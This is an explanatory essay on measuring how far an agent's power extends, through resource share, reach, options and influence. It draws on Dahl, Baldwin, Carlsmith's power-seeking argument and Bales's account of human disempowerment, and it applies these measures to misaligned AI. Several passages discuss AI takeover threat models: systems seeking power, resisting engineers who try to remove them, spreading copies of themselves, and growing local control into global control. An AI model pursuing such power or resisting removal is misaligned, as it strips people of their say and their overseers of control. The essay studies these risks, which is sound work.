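# Measuring how far an agent's power extends: resource share, reach, options and influence

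## What it means for power to be local or global

Power is the capacity to bring about results and, in one common sense, to get other people to do things. Eighteenth-century writers on statecraft thought they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, as the political scientist David Baldwin recounts in *Power and International Relations*. After 1950, many social scientists stopped treating power as something a state owns and began treating it as a relation, in which one party has power over another with respect to some matter. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since taken up the question of how to measure power because they want to know how much of it a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) could gain and keep.

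Power is local when it covers one market, institution or place, and global when it covers the whole world. This distinction can be hard to apply. An investor that owns a sliver of every large company on Earth is present everywhere but may decide nothing, while a utility that runs a single city's only water supply can decide whether people there have water. Which of the two has more extensive power depends on whether one measures how widely an agent is present or how much it can decide.

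### From high-impact power-seeking to disempowerment

A good deal hangs on the distinction in one of the best-known arguments about AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power is good for (65%).
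2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
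6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to civilisation (95%).

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Disempowerment here means a loss of people's power, whether over their own lives or over the direction of civilisation. Premises 4 and 5 both describe AI systems that seek power and do harm in the process, but they differ in how far that power extends. On Carlsmith's original numbers, the first four premises multiply to 13.5% and the first five to 5.4%, so the AI systems stop short of disempowering humanity in three out of five futures with high-impact power-seeking. Carlsmith stresses the difference between the two premises. He does not think that misaligned AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane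 Katrina, would inevitably go on to disempower humanity.

The trillion-dollar marker is a poor guide to how far an agent's power extends, because it measures damage. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, but the virus held no power over anybody in the sense meant here. He also notes that an AI system's main route to power could be peaceful, for instance by selling goods and services that people want. A system that took this route might hold a great deal of power before it did any harm.

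Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but Carlsmith sees no threat to humanity's whole future, because the system does not try to acquire more computing power or resist when engineers come to take the grid away from it. He also considers a harder case, in which people cannot dislodge a misaligned AI but manage to confine its power to some domain. He thinks the situation would probably be dire already by then, and he doubts that the containment would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to expand and its continued presence would give it chances to do so. Local power can therefore be a stage on the way to global power, which a measurement taken at one moment will miss.

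Premise 5 concerns power "in aggregate", so it does not require any single AI system to rule the world. Many systems of similar ability, competing and bargaining with one another, could exclude humans and leave them with almost no power, even if each system had only local power. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have very little power relative to humans although no one human or human institution governs the planet. Two quantities therefore need measuring: how far a given agent's power extends, and how much power people have left.

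David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the same step by questioning motive. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that agents do not necessarily pursue what is useful to them, and that those that do need not pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want wages, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument therefore needs a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. It is fair to require this of any argument about one ambitious system, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to Carlsmith's many competing systems, where each might take a moderate amount of power and the total might still be ruinous. Both writers are discussing degrees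 of power, so neither the premise nor the objection has a definite meaning until we specify what quantity is being measured.

### Power-to and power-over

Carlsmith deliberately defines power loosely, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money, computing hardware and factories all count. He suggests that one can also think of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it likes.

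The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to bring about a wide range of results. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Carlsmith's definition describes power-to, and so does the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. But Carlsmith's conclusion is about people losing power, and some statements of his fourth premise refer to AI systems seeking power over humans. The argument needs a step connecting the two kinds of power, because an agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. Bales builds on this point in a longer argument about when AI power comes at human expense.

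Bales also separates three things that "human disempowerment" might mean.

Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. Plenty of power-over is harmless. For example, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit, so nobody would say that the coach disempowers them. Bales leaves open what makes power-over illegitimate, though one likely factor is whether its holder can use it without regard to the interests of those under it. On this definition, a party can dominate someone just by having such power, even if it never uses it. Bales thinks AI systems would fairly clearly dominate people in this way if they became capable and numerous enough and ran crucial military and economic systems, and he focuses on the more doubtful case in which they actively use their power.

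Incapacitation is the loss of one kind of power-to, the ability to build a good life from day to day, with food, shelter, meaningful pursuits and the company of others.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales takes it to be the central worry in much of the writing on AI takeover. The loss counts as disenfranchisement whether the influence was democratic or belonged to a single dictator, as long as AI systems now play the role that some human process used to play.

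These forms differ in whether they can be local. An AI system that manages a warehouse could dominate only the people who work there, and one that ruined a region's farmland could incapacitate its inhabitants without affecting the rest of humanity. Disenfranchisement comes in degrees, but it can't be local in this way, because people lose their say in the course of civilisation as a whole. They might still eat well, keep their friends and do work they enjoy, so a measure that looked only at daily life would miss the loss. "Global" can therefore refer to the number of people affected or to the scale of the matters decided, and an AI system could score high on one without the other.

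### The parts of a statement about power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. He gives the example of a man who stands on a street corner and silently commands drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but the man has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have some power over the drivers.

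Dahl thought it was not very informative to say only that A has power over B. A fuller description of, for example, an American president's power over Congress would include four components. The base is the stock of resources the president can use to affect others: patronage, the veto, standing with voters and charm. The means are the ways he uses the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the range of responses he can obtain, which might include passing a bill, killing one or holding hearings. The amount is how much more likely a response becomes when he acts. To compare the power of two actors, Dahl added the number of comparable people who respond. Baldwin calls this the domain of power, but "domain" also means a field of activity, so a clearer name is extension, the number of people or institutions an agent can affect. Scope and extension together make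 up an agent's reach.

Dahl held that power, strictly speaking, lies in the responses, that is, in scope, extension and amount. He called the base inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until someone exploits it. Base and means matter only because they help predict the responses, so anyone who could observe the responses directly could compare two actors' power without them. Baldwin adds that no statement about power makes sense without scope and extension. He quotes the political scientist Jack Nagel, who observed that "X has power" sounds complete while "X causes" plainly does not. If power is a kind of causation, "X has power" is also incomplete until it specifies whom X has power over and in what matters.

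In these terms, each candidate measure of an agent's power starts from a different part of Dahl's scheme, or from just outside it.

| Measure | What goes in | Place in Dahl's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Resource share | The fraction of a stated total, such as world wealth, that the agent controls | Base |
| Reach | The issues on which the agent can change what others do, and how many people or institutions it can affect | Scope and extension |
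| Range of options | The futures the agent could bring about | Nearest to means, but requires no one to respond |
| Counterfactual influence | The difference between what happens given the agent's action and what would have happened without it | Amount |
| Control of agendas and preferences | Issues the agent keeps from coming to a decision, and wants it gives to others | Scope, widened beyond open decisions |
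| Guaranteed value | The best result a person can secure whatever the other party does | Outside the scheme: describes the person on the receiving end |

The fit is imperfect in places. Dahl confined power to relations among people, so his account has no place for a count of options, by which a solitary agent could be powerful. That measure belongs with power-to. His components also omit duration. He required that A's action come before B's response, but he did not ask how long A could keep obtaining that response. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns permanent disempowerment, so a complete description of an AI system's power at one moment, with all of Dahl's components filled in, would not settle whether the premise was true.

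Still, the scheme explains why two people can agree on all the facts of a case and disagree about whether the power involved is local. If a system owns nothing but affects many people, someone who looks at the base will call it powerless, while someone who counts the people affected may call it global.

### Why no single scale

Dahl thought it would be ideal to combine the components into one number, but that no satisfactory way of doing so existed. He explained why with an example from his own campus, asking whether he, as a professor, or the New Haven police had more power. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to come to class for a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left for New York or Northampton. The police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit.

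One possible measure multiplies the number of people by the change in probability. The professor then scores about ten, and the police score higher once more than twenty students are liable to overstay. But this treats moving a car as equal to giving up a weekend trip, and a high enough weight on the trip would put the professor ahead again. The ranking depends on that weight, which the concept of power does not determine. Dahl concluded that any answer would be arbitrary unless one was prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable.

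Even the individual components are hard to compare. A father who can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth does not obviously have a wider scope than a neighbour who can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed, although the father controls two responses and the neighbour one. Winning over 49 undergraduates on federal aid to education is not the same as winning over 49 senators. Only changes in probability can be compared directly, and only when the scope and number of respondents are already alike. The study of senators' influence that Dahl describes ranked them separately for foreign policy and taxation, even though the Senate was the only respondent.

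Baldwin reaches the same view of states and explains it by comparing power with money. Buyers can express their purchasing power in one currency whether they want a car or a haircut. Political power has no common unit, so estimates of an actor's overall power will always be open to dispute. Baldwin also lists a component that Dahl's five leave out, the cost of exercising influence and of giving way to it, which makes a single total even harder to reach.

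Dahl thought power could still be compared in some cases. If two actors are alike in every respect but one, the one who is ahead in that respect has more power. By extension, an agent that led on every component would be more powerful on any reasonable weighting. An AI system that controlled everything, facing humans who controlled nothing, would therefore count as globally powerful on any measure. The measures conflict in less extreme cases, where people could still do something about the result. For those cases, Dahl advised letting the purpose of the inquiry determine what counts as comparable. If the purpose is to judge the risk of permanent human disempowerment, a measure is useful to the extent that it tracks that risk, and a measure suited to studying legislatures or share ownership may track it poorly.

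### Four test agents

Real institutions make poor test cases for measures of power because their advantages tend to occur together. A large bank has money, customers, choices and influence, so a measure that ranks it highly may be right by accident. The four agents below are constructed so that having one of these advantages doesn't imply having the others. Any of them could be an AI system, and the descriptions don't depend on what the agents want.

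The fund owns 2% of the world's financial wealth, all of it in company shares. It can buy and sell shares as any investor can, but other parties cast the votes attached to them, and the fund has no say in how they vote.

The payments operator runs one payments system but owns nothing, including the system and the money that passes through it. It can stop the system, but it cannot redirect a payment, change its amount or keep any of it.

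The adviser owns nothing either. A billion people consult it on whatever they choose. It cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, and it cannot carry out the advice for them.

The simulator is a sealed machine that can put itself into any of a million internal states. It has no network connection, no screen and no operator who reads its results, so its state has no effect on anything outside the machine.

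## Share of resources

An agent's resource share is the amount of a chosen resource it holds, divided by the total amount within some boundary. A firm with 30 of a town's 100 delivery vans has a 30% share of the vans. The share describes what Dahl called the base of power. Holsti (1964), in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, complained that scholars had spent years comparing states' iron ore, coal and population, and that few admitted they were measuring only the base of a state's influence. Scholars still make such comparisons because resources are much easier to count than the responses they help to obtain.

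### Which resource, and out of what total

An AI company could own 0.5% of the world's wealth, receive 1% of its income, use 2% of its electricity, run 25% of its computing power and control none of its military force. All five figures would be correct resource shares, though they range from 0% to 25%, and there is no neutral way to choose among them. Kitchen (2026) points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that the choice of metric affects who looks powerful.

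The total used to calculate the share matters just as much. If most of the company's data centres are in one small country, it might run 95% of that country's computing power. That figure would help in judging what the company could demand of the country's government, but it would be a poor guide to the company's power over the world. Choosing the total therefore means deciding, before looking at any data, whether to measure local or global power.

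Some statistics also measure a resource poorly. Kitchen's example is military spending, which rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt contracts, none of which adds to a state's forces. Current spending also leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. National income figures can mislead too. When Nigeria's statisticians updated the basis of their estimates in 2014, the country's measured GDP rose by 89% and its share of world output nearly doubled, although the economy itself had not changed.

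An agent's share also depends on who counts as holding a resource. A cloud company may own chips that an AI developer rents, while the developer's AI system decides from minute to minute what they compute. If all three get full credit, their shares of the chips add up to 300%. Counting only owners gives the AI system a score of zero, however much hardware it runs. Counting operators can overstate power, since it credits a lorry driver with the value of the cargo. An analyst could refine the rule by asking whether the operator can sell, redirect or withhold the resource, but a share does not contain that information.

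### National capability indices

Political scientists have tried to get round the choice of a single resource by averaging several. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives yearly figures for every state from 1816 to 2022 on six indicators. From these the project computes the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It divides a state's figure on each indicator by the total for all states, then takes the plain average of the six shares. A state might have:

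| Indicator | Share of the total for all states |
|---|---|
| Total population | 20% |
| Urban population | 16% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 6% |
| Military personnel | 12% |
| Military expenditure | 2% |
| **CINC score (the average)** | **10%** |

Because every indicator has equal weight, a large population can make up for a small defence budget, and a mistake in one indicator can distort the whole score. An early version of the data contained a typing error that gave Russia about 15 million military personnel for 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting that entry lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

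The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) states that power and material capabilities are not identical, and that the index was not meant to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war. The project left out geography because its effect depends on which two states are being compared, and political institutions because they affect how well a state uses its resources rather than how much it has. The project also acknowledges that the index rests on a sometimes questionable assumption, that equal amounts of an indicator contribute equally to capability wherever they occur, so a conscript with no ammunition counts as much as a trained pilot.

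Other researchers have nevertheless used the index to estimate who would win, usually by taking the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested this ratio on militarised disputes and found that it predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing. A different score, built from the same data using machine learning, performed about ten times better. The resource figures therefore do contain information about who prevails, but the usual way of combining them loses most of it. This method would be hard to apply to AI because it learns the weights from a long record of past disputes, and no such record exists for contests between people and AI systems.

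Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross measures such as GDP or population include resources that a state must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Only what remains can be used against others. As a rough measure of these net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person. If two states each have a GDP of 100, but one has 10 inhabitants and the other has 100, the first scores 100 × 10 = 1,000 and the second 100 × 1 = 100. Beckley reports that the net measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past two centuries more accurately than gross measures do. Gross figures are misleading in cases such as nineteenth-century China, which lost to Britain despite having a much larger population.

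Beckley's reasoning can be applied to an AI system with some care, although his formula can't, because an AI system has no population to divide by. An AI system has to pay for electricity and hardware but doesn't have to support pensioners or schoolchildren, so a given gross share might leave it with more to spend on its aims than the same share would leave a country.

Kitchen warns against confusing power with its successful exercise, and notes that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even though it failed to achieve its goals there. An index could therefore be wrong about who would win a war and still measure power correctly. This defence is weaker when an index is used to assess the risk of disempowerment, where the question is whether people could prevail against a misaligned AI that resisted them. An index that barely predicts who prevails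 is of little use for that purpose.

### Converting resources into influence

Baldwin thinks such indices run into trouble because a resource is useful only for particular purposes. A good hand at poker may be a bad one at bridge. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless in an emergency that calls for conventional bombs, if there's no time to unload them. A stockpile of weapons that deters one neighbour may start an arms race with another. Baldwin therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask about a country's capabilities in general. Anyone estimating Guatemala's power needs to know whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

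Holsti gives a related example of a man who walks into a bank unarmed and demands money. The clerk refuses. When the man returns with a pistol, the clerk hands over the money. A toy pistol would have worked just as well if the clerk had thought it was real. The robber's influence therefore depends on what the clerk believes about his possessions, which an inventory of them would not show.

Some resources, most obviously money, can be converted into nearly anything. Baldwin accepts money as the model of a convertible resource and adds that time and information are also useful in more situations than most resources are. An AI system with enough money could hire people, rent computers and buy companies, so its share of wealth would be a better measure of its general power than its share of steel production.

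The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz go further and suggest that resources become more convertible as a state acquires more of them. Baldwin thinks this confuses the quantity of a resource with its convertibility. A rich person can buy more than a poor one only because they have more dollars, since each dollar is equally convertible. Baldwin seems right about the concept, but his point does little to weaken resource share as a measure, because a party with more resources can usually do more. Baldwin himself expects countries with large economies to influence more people on more issues, other things being equal.

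A more serious limit is that money can buy only what somebody is willing and able to sell. Command of an army and a court's verdict are not normally for sale. Money also depends on institutions continuing to honour it. A government can freeze a bank account or confiscate shares. A misaligned AI that held a tenth of the world's wealth through ordinary bank accounts and share registers would be in a weaker position than one that physically controlled a tenth of the world's power stations and could keep people out of them.

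### Ownership and control of companies

A company share usually carries a vote, so ownership can be converted into a measure of control. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, used this link to estimate how much of the corporate economy each shareholder could control. From a 2007 database of more than 30 million people and firms, they picked out 43,060 transnational corporations, identified mainly by their holdings of at least 10% in companies in more than one country. They then followed the ownership links down to every firm these corporations partly owned and up to everyone who owned part of them, which produced a network of 600,508 members and about a million ownership ties.

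Control of a company has to be inferred from the record of who owns it, and Vitali and colleagues tried three rules for doing this. Their main rule, the majority rule, gives full control to anyone with more than half the shares and none to the other holders. The linear rule makes control equal to the percentage owned. The relative rule squares each holding and divides by the sum of all the squares, which gives a modest stake a lot of control when all the others are tiny. Suppose one investor owns 10% of a company and ninety others own 1% each. The first investor has no control under the majority rule, 10% under the linear rule and about 53% under the relative rule.

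The next step is to add up control along chains of companies. A shareholder's network control is the value of the firms it controls directly, plus whatever those firms control in turn:

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ (*v*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the network control of shareholder *i*, *C*ᵢⱼ is the degree of control that *i* has over firm *j*, and *v*ⱼ is firm *j*'s operating revenue. If A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and B and C each have revenue of 100, then A's ownership share of revenue is 60 + 36 = 96, but under the majority rule A controls all 200.

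This sum overstates control when firms own shares in one another, because it counts the same revenue again on each pass around the loop. In an example with six firms worth 1 each, the formula gives one firm control over a value of 54. Vitali and colleagues corrected this by removing the links that lead back to a firm before computing its control, which lowers the figure to about 3.7. They also corrected for outside shareholders, who would otherwise get credit for an entire loop of firms by owning a small share of one.

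They found that 737 shareholders, 0.61% of all those ranked, held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% accounting for 80% of it. A group of 147 corporations held nearly 40% of the control, and they sat within a core of 1,318 firms that all owned parts of one another, directly or through chains of ownership. Of the 147, 115 were financial firms. Individual rankings again depended heavily on the choice of resource. Walmart was at or near the top by revenue, but its network control was zero because it held no shares in other transnational corporations.

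The weak point is inferring control from ownership. The list of the top 50 includes the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities on behalf of banks and brokers. Many of the others are asset managers that invest their clients' money. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether such institutions use their votes. They cite research in which one large fund group, Fidelity, voted against management only 33% of the time, while eleven others did so more than 60% of the time on average. They reply that a fund can also apply pressure in private, for example by offering its vote in exchange for other business, and conclude that the top holders are at least in a position to exert considerable control.

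That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns what shareholders could do, not how often they do it. In the study's robustness checks, all three rules gave similar results, with between 648 and 763 shareholders holding 80% of control. But all three infer control from ownership, so their agreement is no evidence that ownership brings control. Even a real block of votes may be too small ever to change a result.

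The combined 40% share of the 147 corporations describes the power of a single agent only if they coordinate. Vitali and colleagues call this core an economic "super-entity", but they also say that no study had shown it acting as a bloc. Similarly, a combined share for all AI systems could help to show how little is left for people, as in Carlsmith's scenario of many competing systems, but it would not show that any one system was powerful.

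A share also does not measure how long its holder will keep it. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th in the 2007 data and went bankrupt in September 2008.

### Share against absolute amount

Suppose world output is 100 and people receive all of it. AI systems then expand output to 1,000, of which people receive 200. People's share has fallen from 100% to 20%, but the amount they receive has doubled.

Whether they are worse off depends on what they need resources for. If the population has not grown, each person can have twice as much food, housing and medicine as before, despite their smaller share. Incapacitation, Bales's term for losing the ability to build a good life, depends mainly on the amount. But some things are in fixed supply. If land goes to bidders in proportion to what they spend, people who could once have bought all of it will now get a fifth. Similarly, the value of a budget for a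 lawsuit, an election campaign or a war depends on what the other side can spend. The share is therefore more informative than the amount about disenfranchisement, the loss of humanity's say over the course of civilisation. Bales's case of humans keeping Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy is a larger example of the share falling when the amount does not.

Someone who tracks only people's share of resources can also miss a loss. If a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 50 and AI systems own nothing, people have half as much to live on, but their share is still 100%.

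A resource share also depends on whose share is being measured. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, and that share has fallen since about 1970. The other half consists largely of profits, rent, interest and the earnings of the self-employed, which also go to people. Some of it reaches employees through their pension funds. The fall in employees' share therefore does not show that machines are taking income from people. If AI systems own nothing, people's share of income is 100% whether pay makes up 70% of the total or 10%.

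The pay figure is relevant to how income is divided among people, since far more of them live mainly on wages than on dividends, but it doesn't measure who makes the decisions. AI systems could come to choose what companies produce, whom they hire and where they invest while all the profit still went to human shareholders. People's control over the economy could then shrink a great deal without any change in their share of income.

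### The four test agents

The scores depend on whether one counts what an agent owns or what it operates.

| Agent | Share by ownership | Share by operation |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 2% of financial wealth | 2% of financial wealth |
| Payments operator | 0% | The payments system, and perhaps all the money passing through it |
| Adviser | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator | 0% | One machine's part of the world's computing power |

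The fund's 2% would be lower if the total included land and houses. The share represents real wealth, and the fund could move markets by selling. But other parties cast the fund's votes, so the figure does not measure its say in how companies behave, although the linear rule in Vitali and colleagues' study would imply a 2% say.

Neither column is satisfactory for the payments operator. A score of zero misses its ability to stop the system, while the operating figure includes money that it can't spend or redirect. The simulator and the adviser both score zero or close to it. That is correct for the simulator, which affects nothing outside itself, but the adviser has the trust of the people who consult it. Dahl would have included that trust in its base, as he did a president's standing with voters, but there is no world total of trust to divide it by. The only number in the adviser's description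 is the billion people who ask for its advice.

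## Number of domains and people affected

An adviser that owns nothing has no resource share, even if a billion people consult it. A measure of reach gives it a much higher score, because it counts people and issues instead of assets. A table can show an agent's reach, with issues down the side, groups of people or institutions along the top, and the degree of influence (Dahl's "amount of power") in each cell.

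Suppose a regional bank has an AI system that decides on loans and answers customers' questions. Its reach might look like this:

| | Households (200,000) | Local firms (5,000) | Town councils (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Insurance | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hiring | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The first cell means that a household is 70 percentage points more likely to take out a given loan if the system approves it than if it doesn't. Someone who counted domains would report only that the system has influence in three, and would report the same if every figure above zero were 0.01.

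Counting domains and people separately also leaves out which people an agent affects in which domains. Suppose one agent decides what one village eats and what news another village reads, while a second agent decides both things for both villages. Each affects two domains and two villages, but the second affects four combinations of domain and village, twice as many as the first.

Counts of connections are especially misleading. In May 2026, OpenAI launched personal finance tools for ChatGPT that can link to accounts at more than 12,000 institutions (Quartz, 2026). The access is read-only, so ChatGPT can analyse balances and debts but can't move money at any of them. Its advice might still affect what users do with their money, but that influence depends on how many people follow the advice, and the number of linked institutions doesn't indicate how large it is.

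### Influence on one issue and on another

Dahl criticised a study of a large Southern city for ignoring differences between issues. The researcher gave local leaders a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project facing the community. He inferred from the answers that a few people at the top made the key decisions. Dahl objected that the leaders might have named different people for taxes, schools and attracting industry. The answers to a single question couldn't show whether the city had one ruling group or several, each powerful on its own issue.

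Dahl and two colleagues ranked US senators by influence separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. They studied the 34 senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. Ideally they would have compared how the Senate voted when a senator worked for a measure, worked against it, or did nothing, but no record of such efforts existed. They instead treated each senator's own recorded vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand.

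They then compared senators in pairs. Suppose the Senate passed 70% of the measures that Senator George favoured and Senator Knowland opposed, but only 40% of those that Knowland favoured and George opposed. George would rank above Knowland. Dahl's results sort the senators into three levels of influence on each subject:

| | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
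|---|---|---|---|
| **High on tax** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Medium on tax** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Low on tax** | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Only three senators (George, Hoey and Maybank) ranked high on both foreign policy and tax, while ten ranked high on one and low on the other. Eleven senators ranked high on foreign policy and 12 on tax, so about four would appear on both lists by chance. A senator's influence on one subject therefore did not help predict his influence on the other. Committee seats may partly explain this. Five of the six senators with at least five years on the Finance Committee ranked high on tax, and four of the six with at least five years on the Foreign Relations Committee ranked high on foreign policy.

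Dahl acknowledged a flaw in the method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank at the top without influencing anyone. A senator who copied a powerful colleague would rank as high as that colleague. Dahl gave the hypothetical example of Hoey copying George, with no evidence that he did. But a good guesser would probably guess well on both subjects, so chameleons should make the two lists overlap more than they otherwise would. The small number of comparisons is a bigger concern. Of 561 possible pairs, the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax. The rankings may therefore be imprecise, and imprecise rankings can look unrelated even when senators' influence on the two subjects is related.

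Dahl's later research in New Haven supports the same conclusion. He looked at who successfully initiated policies in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the most influential people differed from one area to the next.

Influence in one area need not carry over to another, but it might do so more easily for an AI system than for a senator. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its skills extend across many fields. Access and trust carry over less easily. A hospital that lets a system schedule operations hasn't given it any say over the hospital's budget. Showing that an AI system has wide reach therefore requires evidence of its influence in each domain, not just of its capability.

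### The problem of counting domains

Suppose one agent has influence over lending, insurance and share trading, and another over farming and shipping. The first agent leads by three domains to two. If an analyst counts all three of its domains as one, "finance", the second agent leads by two to one, although neither agent's influence has changed.

Dahl considered two rules for deciding whose scope is larger. Under the strict rule, A's scope is larger than B's only if A can obtain every response that B can and at least one more. This requires no judgement about which responses matter most, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If each agent has an even chance of influencing any given issue, the strict rule ranks 59% of pairs when there are three issues, but only 11% when there are ten. Real agents' influence is less random than this, but an agent with even one exclusive domain can never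 be outranked. A bank that influenced nearly everything in a town would not outrank a parish priest if the priest alone could decide the time of Sunday mass. The formal dominance order applies a similar rule to the futures an agent can bring about.

Dahl's looser rule treats a broad category of responses as comparable and counts them. This ranks far more pairs, but the researcher has to choose the category. One researcher might count every Senate vote, another only votes on foreign policy, and a third only foreign policy votes that involve large sums. Dahl thought each choice could be right for a particular study. There are a great many possible categories. Baldwin recalls that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

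Counting people raises fewer of these problems, because a person is a more natural unit than a domain, but institutions complicate the count. An agent that can change a finance minister's decision on pensions may affect millions of people who have never dealt with it, so an analyst has to decide whether to count the minister, the pensioners or both. Even an agent that deals directly with a million people may affect each of them only slightly.

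### Weighting domains by what depends on them

A possible repair is to give each domain a weight according to how much else depends on it. Electricity then counts for more than film recommendations, because hospitals, water pumps and cinemas all stop without it. A weighted measure of reach could take this form:

*R* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *n*ⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of people in group *j*, *m*ᵢⱼ is the agent's degree of influence over them on issue *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that issue. The weight might be the percentage of people's other activities that would stop if this one did for a month. Suppose two systems each have a degree of influence of 0.5 over the same 1,000 people. The first has this influence in five leisure markets, each with a weight of 1, and scores 2,500. The second has it only in electricity, with a weight of 50, and scores 25,000.

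Research on economic coercion gives some reason to think such weights reflect something real. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe the world economy as a set of networks that tend to grow unequally. For example, a new bank wants to join the messaging system that other banks already use, so the biggest system gets bigger. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can shut others out. They call this the chokepoint effect.

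Their main example is Swift, a cooperative of financial institutions that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Swift's *CEO's annual letter to shareholders* reports more than 11,500 institutions in 224 countries and territories in 2024, and an average of over 53 million messages a day. When the European Union, under pressure from the United States, banned messaging services for Iranian banks in 2012, Iran's major financial institutions, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system. A count of domains would miss this importance, because messaging between banks is one narrow domain and would count no more than greeting cards.

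Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a close alliance must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitutes in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to do much more harm than it suffers. The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020, but this was not a chokepoint, because American factories quadrupled their N95 mask output within a year. Rare earths pass all three tests. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, but Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. A measure based on the value of trade would miss nearly all of this power.

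A weight is also meaningless without a period of time. Masks would have had a high weight over one month and a low one over a year. The weight of rare earths falls much more slowly, because a new mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

Adding weights can also count the same loss twice. If shops need payments and payments need electricity, an agent that controls both electricity and payments is credited twice for closing the shops. Vitali and colleagues faced a similar problem when firms owned shares in one another. An analyst can avoid double counting by estimating the loss if all of an agent's domains stopped at once, but this requires a model of how the parts of the whole economy depend on one another.

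Fishman's third test needs care when the agent is an AI system. A system that runs on the local grid would harm itself by cutting off the electricity, just as a country harms itself by refusing to sell its main export. It therefore has a reason not to do so, unless it has its own generators or copies of itself elsewhere.

Dependency weights replace an arbitrary count of domains with an estimate that evidence can help to inform. They do not overcome Dahl's objection that power has no common unit, because someone still has to decide how a closed hospital compares with a closed shop. They also show why local and global power are hard to separate, since control of one industry in one country can be local by any count of domains and still affect production worldwide.

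### Stopping a system and directing it

The harm an agent could do by stopping a system is a poor measure of how far the agent can direct it. A saboteur who can cut a railway line can prevent every train from running, but only the railway's controllers can send a train to a particular city. Dependency weights measure the ability to stop a system, so an agent with a high weighted score might be able to cause enormous damage and still be unable to get anything built.

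An agent that can block an activity can sometimes influence other matters by threatening to block it or offering to relent. Excluding Iranian banks from Swift gave American and European officials something to trade in talks over Iran's nuclear programme, though it did not let them make Iran's decisions. Iran's foreign minister treated an end to the ban as a top priority in the talks, and the eventual deal lifted it. Since other sanctions were also in force, the case doesn't show how much of Iran's willingness to negotiate came from the Swift ban alone.

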